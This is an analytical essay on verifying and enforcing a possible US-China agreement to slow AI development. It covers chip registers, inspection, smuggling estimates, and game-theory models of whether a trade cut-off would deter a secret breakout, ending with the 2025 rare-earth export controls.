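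Serial numbers also make it easier to check a country's declarations. If 1% of the chips on its register are missing from their declared locations, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Inspectors need the suppliers' records to detect chips that were never registered. They also need to add up the gaps over several years, because a state could divert a few chips at a time and stay within each year's margin.

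Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 processors, more than a third of the total, is far too large to be a counting error. But it doesn't show where the missing processors are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Such a gap justifies an inspection or a demand for documents, but allies asked to stop their sales to China would probably want more evidence.

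### How many chips could governments find?

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from production onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. One reason is that a state could use *distributed training*, in which several sites work on one model over a network. If splitting 100,000 chips among twenty sites made the run cost 30% more, a government set on cheating would pay the extra. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI, and some run classified government networks that no state would willingly open to foreigners. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips.

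Scher and Thiergart's scheme starts with a register in which each country lists its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors check a random sample, and cameras and controlled exits keep chips from leaving unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running within a year, but that secure location tracking built into the chips is at least two years away. The hardest part would be finding the millions of chips already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. All this assumes worldwide political will comparable to America's after the September 11 attacks, and opponents ready to spend billions of dollars on evasion. It also assumes that no highly capable AI has yet discovered another way to make advanced chips.

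In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and open their data centres to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of them in data centres too large to hide and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, similarly estimated that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Governments might still choose not to declare them.

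The estimate depends on how well each side prepares. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) quotes the passage that seems to be the estimate's source. According to the passage, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project gives that range an 80% probability, and the post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

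The 1.4% is a share of the world's computing power, so China could hide a much larger share of its own. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. If that share were the same when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's computing power would be about 15% of China's. Astral Codex Ten's claim that Washington could be confident of locating at least 98.5% of *China's* chips is therefore stronger than the quoted passage supports.

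The hidden amount would also be large in absolute terms. The project's median estimate, before allowing for the chance of later discovery, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for fifteen simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. The project's answer is that legal programmes would have vastly more computing power than a secret one, and Astral Codex Ten reports its calculation that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That is a good answer if the agreement is meant to stop a cheat from overtaking everyone else, but finding 98.5% of the chips is not enough to prevent every training run above a fixed size, if that is the aim.

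Governments are far below this figure today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) systematically searched public sources and found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Company records would help a great deal, but someone would have to compel the companies and their customers to hand them over.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

A supplier can refuse to sell to customers who won't let it check where its products go. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department may check weapons buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues suggest treating AI hardware the same way. Nvidia already inspects some customers for its own purposes. Epoch describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Yet Epoch also lists that order among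 its smuggling cases, so a visit by the seller is of little use unless the inspector is looking for violations.

Dependence can thus buy access that a state would otherwise refuse. Let V be the value to the buyer of the inspected supply, A the value of the best supply it can get without inspection, and S the harm it expects from letting inspectors in. The buyer accepts if

V − A > S

A supplier can make its supply conditional on inspection. The more the buyer depends on the supplier, the larger V − A becomes, and the more intrusive an inspection the buyer will tolerate.

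The Biden administration tried to use this leverage on third countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that under the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, data centre companies that wanted easier access to American chips would have had to track their chips worldwide and report on them regularly. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, before companies had to comply. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai object that American controls on small chip purchases pull even minor, scattered buyers around the world into Washington's regulatory network. They add that projects with more than 1,000 chips also need prior American approval.

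China would be harder to persuade. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how new American licensing reopened a path for H200 sales to China in January 2026, and the United States could make inspections a condition of such licences. But Chinese companies have ordered few H200s even without an inspection requirement. Beijing might also object to tracking. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoors.

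China has no comparable way to see inside American data centres, because it doesn't supply their processors. It does collect information through its rare earth licences. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Chinese officials were asking foreign buyers for production details and confidential customer lists. Beijing could learn a good deal about carmakers and motor manufacturers from these, but almost nothing about AI training. To count American chips, China would have to rely on records from Nvidia, South Korean memory makers and TSMC in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. It could threaten to withhold rare earths unless it got those records, but it would still have to judge whether they were accurate.

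### Inspectors see more than compliance

The term S in the inequality may be very large. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, *American Political Science Review*, 2020) argues that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but that the same transparency may help its rival to attack it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not agree, even though both would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq's fears had a basis, since American intelligence used the United Nations inspections there in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the security services around Saddam Hussein.

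A rival could use a register of AI chips to target spying, hacking and possibly missile strikes. Checking what the chips compute would expose even more, because an inspector with access to the code might learn how a model works or copy its weights. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some of the futures where verification is needed, governments will guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Friedman makes the same objection to *Plan A* in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that even a system designed to work without trust requires each side to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, and the other side not to use inspections for spying.

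Supply records partly answer this objection, since a memory maker in South Korea already knows how many stacks it has shipped. A body that both sides accepted could compare such figures with a country's declaration and report only the number of missing chips. Inspectors would need to enter a data centre only if the figures didn't match, and they could count chips without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI chips out of sensitive military facilities so that a visit reveals less.

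Engineers are also working on ways to check computations without revealing them. In one scheme, a data centre both sides trust would repeat part of a declared task and report only whether the result matched. In another, a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case and monitor its activity. Kokotajlo estimates that verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. But Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years to design, test and fit the secure processors. Friedman also points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

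Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects research of this kind to reduce the security risks of verification, but sees severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore much stronger against rules on military uses of AI than against a limit on large training runs. The information each side would give up in a simple count of civilian chips seems tolerable, particularly if suppliers already hold most of it.

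### What a count of chips leaves out

Even with a perfect count of a country's chips, inspectors would not know what the chips were doing. The forbidden run described earlier, with 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, takes 240 million chip-hours. A country with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would need only 2.7% of them. To rule it out, the country would have to show how it used more than 97% of its chip-hours. A run at the threshold in the EU's AI Act would be about 35 times smaller, and to rule that out the country would have to show how it used more than 99.9%.

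The country can't meet that standard with its own paperwork alone. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief for its members, warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. A physical restriction may be easier to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, the limits would also hamper legitimate work with images and video.

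Chips that China makes for itself are harder to count from abroad. The half of Huawei's 2026 output that uses Chinese-made memory leaves no record with any foreign memory maker. Foreign governments would have to estimate output based on the machines in Chinese factories and any materials those factories import. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes an estimate without inside access by adding up the chips that China could have obtained from every source, and a companion article works backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Such estimates can show whether a declaration is roughly plausible, but they would not reveal a few tens of thousands of missing chips. Better figures would require auditors inside SMIC's factories, and the threat of losing foreign supplies becomes less persuasive as those factories improve.

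Smuggling makes even the records that foreign suppliers keep less reliable. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect is uncertain (Epoch's central guess is a quarter). Burga notes that shell companies are quick to set up, while investigators can take years to expose one. Chipmakers' customer lists are therefore least reliable for the buyers that inspectors would most want to find. Epoch points out that smuggling is still easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. But late discovery may not be enough to enforce an agreement if the chips have already finished a forbidden run.

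Training on ordinary phones and computers is a smaller worry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training a leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world, too many for any government to use secretly.

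More efficient algorithms are a greater problem because they reduce the number of chips that a violator needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a dangerous model takes N chips today, then after t years it takes

N / 3ᵗ

A model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. In the worked example, the inspectors' margin of error is close to 11,000 chips without serial numbers and close to 3,700 with them.

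## When the loss of trade would deter cheating

Technical work on verification often assumes that a government caught hiding chips will have something to fear. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose tamper-resistant processors that would verify what an AI chip does. Their plan for defending the system focuses on detection and assumes that some form of retaliation will then deter attackers. A trade cut-off could be that retaliation, and game theory can be used to compare the loss it would cause with what the government hopes to gain from cheating.

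### One round and many

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard model of a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose two governments have agreed to pause AI development. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do best if it raced while the other paused, and worst if it paused while the other raced. Racing is the better choice for each government whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

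Repetition can change this. If the governments face the same choice every year, one that cheats gains something at once but loses the benefits of cooperation in later years. Let g be the one-off gain from cheating, or *temptation*, and h the loss in each later year. Governments usually care less about distant losses than near ones, so let each year count δ times as much as the year before, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If the other side responds by ending cooperation for good, the total loss is

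δh + δ²h + δ³h + … = δ/(1 − δ) × h

and the agreement holds as long as

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × h

The number δ reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the relationship lasts another year. With δ = 0.7, all future losses together weigh 2.33 times as much as a single year's loss, and with δ = 0.9 they weigh nine times as much. A government that expects a war soon, or a leader who expects to lose office, has a low δ and is hard to deter with future losses.

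### Hostages for a promise

Medieval rulers sometimes backed a treaty by sending a son to live at the other ruler's court as a hostage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear balance as a modern version of this exchange, since each side could destroy the other's cities. Mutual supply chain dependence is a much milder version, with American car plants and Chinese chip factories as the hostages.

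In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea to business. A company that builds a plant to serve one customer has made an investment that it can't easily reverse or use elsewhere. Williamson pointed out that such investments support both commitments, which partners make to each other to protect a relationship, and threats, which one side makes on its own to gain an advantage. The investments that tie the American and Chinese economies together fit neither description well, because companies made them for profit and nobody meant them to guarantee a promise. A government can also withdraw this kind of hostage without announcing it, by stockpiling or finding other suppliers.

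Trade has two more weaknesses as a hostage. Cutting it off destroys value without compensating anyone, whereas a cash bond can go to the victim if the other party cheats. A hostage also works best when it is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, who then has no reason to harm it unless the giver cheats. Advanced chips don't meet this condition, because Washington has strategic reasons to deny them to China even if China keeps its promises. Beijing could therefore reasonably fear that the United States would look for a pretext to cut off supply.

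### Lending strength from trade to AI

The threat of losing cooperation in one area can deter cheating in another. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies firms that compete in several markets and would like to keep prices high in all of them. A firm that undercuts its rival in one market risks a price war in every market where they meet. If the firms have more to lose in one market than is needed to deter undercutting there, the surplus can sustain collusion in another market where the temptation would otherwise be too great. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) extends the argument to governments and calls the surplus *slack enforcing power*, the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating.

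Bernheim and Whinston's argument concerns what Vaaßen calls enforcement linkage, in which a violation on one issue brings sanctions on another. Linkage can also mean negotiating two issues together, or pressing states to join one agreement by threatening the benefits they get under another, as conditional supply may do.

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, worked out the condition for trade and environmental policy. If any violation ends cooperation on both issues, a government that decides to break one promise has no reason to keep the other, so it breaks both at once. The temptations therefore add up, and so do the losses:

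g(AI) + g(trade) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [h(AI) + h(trade)]

An invented example with δ = 0.7 shows the effect.

| Arrangement | Temptation | Loss per year | Total future loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pact alone | 10 | 2 | 4.7 | No |
| Trade deal alone | 1 | 6 | 14.0 | Yes |
| AI and trade linked | 11 | 8 | 18.7 | Yes |
| Linked, with an AI temptation of 20 | 21 | 8 | 18.7 | No |

On its own, the AI pact would hold only between governments with a δ of at least 0.83. Linking it to trade lowers that threshold to 0.58. But if the AI temptation exceeds 17.7, a government would break both agreements, including a trade deal that would have survived by itself. Even when the linked agreement holds, a smaller shock is enough to end it, because its surplus is 7.7, compared with 13 for the trade deal alone.

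Limão calls this a *reallocation of enforcement*. When two policies are unrelated, linking them strengthens cooperation on one and weakens it on the other. In Limão's model, stricter environmental rules come with higher tariffs. Linkage can strengthen cooperation on both only if the policies interact in certain ways. For example, a tariff on cars and an emissions tax on the car industry both affect the price of cars, so a government's choice of one changes what it gains from the other.

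Chips and AI development also interact, in ways that both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A state racing to develop AI needs chips more than one that is pausing, so a chip cut-off hurts it more, and the joint punishment exceeds the sum of the separate ones. But hoarding chips and racing also bring a greater gain together than separately, which increases the temptation to do both. Rare earths have little effect on how fast either side trains models, so a threat to withhold them can add only the trade relationship's existing strength to the AI pact.

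Linking agreements does not help if none of them has deterrence to spare. Neubauer (1999) notes that if firms and markets are all alike, pooling does not affect whether collusion is possible. Two AI pacts like the one in the example would have a combined temptation of 20 and a combined future loss of 9.3, so they would still fail if linked. A trade truce that both governments keep threatening to abandon may also have no deterrence to spare.

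Linking trade to an AI agreement also complicates the negotiations. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon treats cooperation as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then have to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fearon argues that a long future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will last. Adding trade gives both governments more to lose by cheating but also more terms to dispute.

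These calculations treat each side as a single player, which is unrealistic when the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control so much of the supply. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to punishment by third parties. An AI pact between the United States and China would need the Dutch to punish violations, and they would do so only if they expected to lose something themselves by letting a violation pass.

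### A breakout that ends the game

Repeated games deter cheating because players can punish it in later rounds. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. An uncertain ending is less harmful because δ already accounts for the chance that the relationship stops. A breakout is more dangerous because the cheater can cause the ending.

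Suppose the forbidden model has a probability q of giving its owner a lead so great that nobody can punish it any more. It might, for example, design substitutes for the withheld imports or disable an opponent's defences. The expected loss from cheating then shrinks to

(1 − q) × δ/(1 − δ) × h

In the linked example, the future loss of 18.7 falls below the temptation of 11 once q exceeds 0.41. This is a generous estimate of how well trade deters cheating, because the temptation doesn't include the value of winning.

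Whether the loss of trade would deter cheating therefore depends heavily on how long a breakout takes to become decisive. The AI Futures Project calculates that a small secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from hidden chips. In that case, q is low and a trade penalty has years to take effect. A large programme close to the frontier, with AI doing much of the research, might need only months.

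### A pause with a shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers the faster case. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, replaces the endless series of rounds with a single decision during a three-year pause. Each government either complies or secretly advances. A government that advances undetected for long enough wins, and nobody can punish it afterwards.

One country leads by six months when the pause begins. The follower would need twelve months to catch up if it cheated, because about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The response window at the start of the pause is therefore twelve months.

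Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control over the outcome, which the two share equally unless one of them wins outright. Catastrophe would wipe out both values. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs for cooperation (C), a successful breakout (T) and an open race (R) are then

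C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

A country that keeps waiting while the other advances gets only 0.6, whereas a race gives it 1.0, so it would prefer to restart its own programme if it discovered a breakout in time. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the results illustrate how the parts of the model interact and don't forecast how long a real agreement would last.

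Let m be the monitoring rate, meaning the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, and let w be the response window in months. A cheater escapes discovery throughout the window with probability e⁻ᵐʷ. If it escapes it gets T, and if inspectors catch it in time it gets R. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

e⁻ᵐʷ × T + (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) × R ≤ C

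which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. A twelve-month window then requires a monitoring rate of 0.032 per month, which gives inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheater gains 0.7, while one who is caught loses 1.5. But a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

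Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each country's payoff from the pause is 1.5 higher than from the race, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the *critical window*.

The actual window shrinks throughout the pause because Gan assumes that each country's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It drops below the critical 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, after which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

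### Adding a trade penalty

A cheater in Gan's game faces no penalty beyond the return to racing. The game doesn't include trade, but adding it is simple. Suppose that a country caught in time also loses trade worth L, so that its payoff falls to R − L. The required monitoring becomes

m = ln[(T − R + L)/(C − R + L)] / w

With L = 1, the logarithm is ln(3.2/2.5), or 0.247, and the critical window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.44 months. Gan puts the follower's catch-up time at 4.45 months in month 30.6, so the agreement would last almost a year longer. The table shows this extension for several sizes of loss, with dates read or interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.

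| Trade loss L | Chance of timely detection needed | Critical window | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gan's game) | 32% | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 6.5 months | About 20½ |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.4 months | About 25½ |
| 1 | 22% | 4.4 months | About 30½ |

A loss of 1 on this scale equals everything that survival is worth to a country apart from strategic control. If that value stands for a country's whole economy, a more realistic loss is perhaps 0.1, roughly what Canada or Mexico would lose in a complete break with the United States. Such a loss would extend the agreement by only six or seven weeks. Leaders may weigh trade more heavily than this, because shortages and layoffs can drive them from office long before anyone knows who has won the race. But the extra year in the last row of the table depends on a penalty far larger than cutting off selected goods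 would normally impose.

A trade penalty would matter more between well-matched rivals. Gan considers two countries with equal AI abilities and computing power, where a breakout becomes decisive once the cheater has made six months' worth of full-speed progress. The response window is at most six months, which is less than the critical 6.89 months, so the agreement can't start. With L = 1, it could start and would hold for about six months.

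Above all, these figures assume that the cut-off is certain once inspectors have caught a cheater. Limão makes the same assumption about linked punishments and concedes that a government might not carry them out. If the cheater sees only a 50% chance of a cut-off, a loss of 1 counts as 0.5, and the agreement ends about five months earlier. The figures also assume that the penalty stays the same size throughout the pause, although a target can spend that time stockpiling. The calculation leaves out the sender's own losses.

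The extension also leaves a country free to reject the agreement without losing any trade. Under conditional supply, a country would also lose that trade by refusing, so it would accept more expensive monitoring to stay in the agreement. If both countries would lose 1 by refusing, the critical window would fall further, to about 2.7 months. The agreement would no longer be voluntary in Gan's sense, because each country would be accepting the monitoring partly to avoid a penalty.

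Gan may also understate the trade penalty's effect by treating a successful breakout as final, so that the winner never suffers the penalty. If other states could still make the winner lose 0.7, cheating would bring no more than compliance (3.2 − 0.7 = 2.5), even with no chance of timely discovery. Other states might still be able to impose that loss. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts cheating on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule, because the follower's research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The breakout would therefore be decisive only if the follower used its temporary lead to do something with lasting effects.

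### False alarms

Gan's game leaves out mistaken findings, and the pooled condition assumes that everyone can see who cheated. Real inspectors would have to decide how large a gap in the chip count to treat as a violation. In the earlier example, their margin of error was about 10,400 chips without serial numbers and 3,200 with them. If they report a violation whenever the gap exceeds twice the margin, an innocent country has a 2.3% chance of being falsely accused in each annual count, or about 7% over three years. Under the same rule, a country that hides 10,000 chips has an 87% chance of being caught if the inspectors have serial numbers, but only 15% if they don't.

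Without serial numbers, the inspectors could catch more cheats by raising the alarm at a single margin, which would detect the 10,000 hidden chips nearly half the time. But an innocent country would then face a 16% chance of accusation each year and a 40% chance over three years.

Linkage makes such mistakes more damaging. A false alarm in an ordinary AI pact ends the pact, but in a linked agreement it also disrupts trade that both countries were conducting honestly. *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact* (Thomas and Willig, 2006) examines a similar danger for firms, where trouble in one market spreads to others in which nothing was wrong.

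Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of how likely false alarms can be before a trade penalty is no longer worth having. At the start of the pause, a penalty of 1 cuts each country's cost for the required monitoring from 0.86 to 0.56, a saving of about 0.31. But with each false alarm, the accused country loses an extra 1. The penalty is worth having only if the chance of a false alarm over the whole 36-month pause is below about 31%, or about 1% a month. The true limit is probably lower, because a country that may lose its trade even if it complies has less reason to comply.

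A temporary cut-off would limit the damage. In the linked example with δ = 0.7, a cheater would lose 9.5 if both forms of cooperation stopped for two years, which is less than the temptation of 11. A three-year stop would raise the loss to 12.3, enough to outweigh the temptation. So a three-year suspension would deter cheating about as well as a permanent one, without letting a mistake end the relationship, provided both sides believed that cooperation would resume. The governments could also hold back the trade penalty until inspectors had visited the suspect site, though confirming a finding would use up part of the response window.

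### Can any trade loss match the prize?

*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. A government that expected to control such a system first might accept the loss of some imports, especially if it thought the system would soon make those imports unnecessary. A trade penalty of fixed size deters less as the value of control grows. In Gan's original example, where strategic control is worth 4, a trade loss of 1 reduces the required monitoring by 36%. If control is worth 40, the same loss reduces it by only 8%.

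The reply is that the prize is worth something only if the winner survives to enjoy it. With p as the probability that a lone breakout ends in catastrophe, Gan's payoff for a successful breakout is

T = (1 − p) × (1 + 4) − 0.8

At Gan's figure of 20%, this gives 3.2. At 30% it gives 2.7, and at 34% it gives 2.5, the same as cooperation, so a government would gain nothing by cheating even if nobody were watching. Raising p from 20% to 30% shortens the critical window from 6.89 months to about 2.3, a larger effect than a trade loss of 1 has, even though that loss is very large. On these numbers, persuading a rival that a secret project could kill its own citizens would do more to deter cheating than threatening its imports. If the prize were ten times as large, however, the danger would have to reach about 52% before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

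A danger affects leaders' decisions only if they believe in it, and they may think their own engineers are more careful than the other side's. Bessent reasons this way when he argues that an American lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. A leader who holds that view will consider a breakout at home a precaution, even while seeing a rival's as a catastrophe.

A more dangerous race also makes the leader less willing to respond to cheating. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, but in the full scenario the paper draws on, an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme if the follower cheats. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it. In Gan's simulation, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have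 made a race safer.

A trade cut-off looks most attractive in those first months because it would punish the cheater without adding a second dangerous project, but it would then have to deter cheating on its own. With the payoffs of the main example, a cheater that lost only trade would still get 3.2 − L. If L were below 0.7, cheating would still be the better choice even if discovery were certain. If L were 1, inspectors would need a 70% chance of catching the cheater in time. Even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, that would require a response window of nearly 22 months, and the follower's window in Gan's scenario is never longer than twelve months. A cut-off would deter better if it also slowed the forbidden project, but that is unlikely once the chips are in place.

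## Would a government carry out the cut-off? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

A cut-off would rarely stop a forbidden training run already under way, so its main purpose would be to discourage the next violation. To carry out the cut-off, the injured government would have to give up sales and risk a *counter-cut*, in which the target withholds something in return.

### What a cut-off costs the sender

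Suppose American inspectors have found a forbidden run in China, and Washington is deciding whether to stop supplying chips and machine servicing. On an invented scale, the cut-off would do 6 units of harm to China over the following year and 1 to the United States, through lost sales. Washington expects a benefit of 1 from slowing the project and 3 from discouraging later violations. If China could not respond, Washington would have a net gain of 3 and would carry out the threat.

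Now suppose that China can withhold rare earths, which would cost the United States 5 and China 1 in lost export income.

| | China cannot respond | China responds with a counter-cut |
|---|---|---|
| China's loss | 6 | 7 |
| Cost to the United States | 1 | 6 |
| Benefit to the United States of punishing | 4 | 4 |
| Does punishing pay? | Yes | No |

Mutual dependence has made the punishment more painful for China and also less likely. If v is the benefit of punishing, s the sender's lost sales, r the harm from a counter-cut and p the chance of one, a cut-off pays only if

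v > s + p × r

With these numbers, Washington will act only if it thinks the chance of a Chinese counter-cut is below 60%. China has good reason to make one, because it would lose 1 by doing so and might end a cut-off from which it loses 6. A counter-cut is therefore worth trying if it raises the chance of a quick end by more than one in six.

If Washington goes ahead anyway and China responds, the two countries together lose 13 a year. Both would then be better off lifting all restrictions and starting again, even allowing for the 4 that Washington gains from punishing. The prospect of *renegotiation* weakens the threat, because a cheater that expects a settlement counts only the losses before it. If the cheater expects a 50% chance of punishment and a settlement after three months, its expected loss falls from 7 to about 0.9.

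The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a threat to end cooperation for good fails their test for surviving renegotiation, since both players would rather resume. A punishment can survive if the injured player benefits from it, for example if the cheater has to keep cooperating for several rounds while the other takes advantage. A state caught training a forbidden model might pay compensation, or sell rare earths below the market price for a year, and the injured side would have no reason to end the punishment early. But the cheater would accept this punishment only to avoid something worse, so the threat of a cut-off would still have to be believable.

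### Making the threat believable

A government may punish at a loss to protect its reputation. In the example, Washington gains 3 from discouraging later violations. That could come from avoiding a loss of about 1.3 a year, if each year counts 0.7 times as much as the one before. If each year counted 0.8 times as much, avoiding the same yearly loss would be worth 5.2. The total benefit of punishing would then be 6.2, slightly more than the 6 Washington would lose by punishing, so it would act. A president with two years left in office may not give later years that much weight. China also has a reputation to protect, and if it has retaliated against every earlier cut-off, Washington will expect it to retaliate against the next one.

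Automatic rules take some of the decision away from the government. A *snapback* restores suspended penalties unless the parties act to stop it, so the penalties return even if a hesitant government does nothing. However, the governments that write such a rule can usually suspend it, and an automatic penalty may do a lot of damage before anyone discovers that there was no violation.

Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first makes the rest believable. Washington could begin by stopping a tenth of the supplies. Even if China made a proportional cut in return, Washington would lose only 0.6, and it would learn how China responds before risking more. But each small step uses up part of the response window and alerts China, which can then stockpile.

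Leaders can also make it politically harder to back down by threatening a cut-off in public. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader who retreats from a public threat suffers politically at home, and that this risk makes the threat more believable abroad. Michael Tomz found some support for this in survey experiments published in 2007, where Americans thought less of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who had stayed out. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders seldom commit themselves so clearly, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches an earlier threat. In a trade cut-off, leaders also face pressure to back down from companies and workers who lose customers or supplies.

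### Rare earths and the first retreat

The trade conflict of 2025 tested several of these ideas, although it began over tariffs. By 2 April, Trump had announced tariffs totalling 54% on Chinese goods, according to the chronology in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). On 4 April, China announced a 34% tariff in response and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

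*Announcement No.18 of 2025*, from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), requires licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with many of their alloys and compounds and some of the magnets that contain them. It took effect at once and applied to every destination. The ministry's stated reasons were national security and non-proliferation, and it did not mention tariffs or the United States. Because the rule requires licences but does not ban exports, officials can tighten or loosen supply by changing how quickly they approve applications, without ever having to announce a cut-off or admit to ending one.

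China's exports of rare earth magnets halved that April as exporters struggled with permit applications that could run to hundreds of pages (Shepardson, Reuters, *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments*). On 4 June, CLEPA, the trade association for European car parts makers, reported that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications and that several European plants and production lines had already shut (*Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European*, 2025). Suzuki stopped making some models, according to Fortune (*How China's embrace of rare earth export controls is hitting the global*, 2025).

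Ford closed its Chicago Explorer factory for a week in May. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, described the supply of magnets as "hand-to-mouth" in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported on 13 June. So China's licensing had helped to stop a large American factory within two months. Two car industry associations had also written to the Trump administration about the shortage. The European companies also suffered, though the tariff dispute was between Washington and Beijing.

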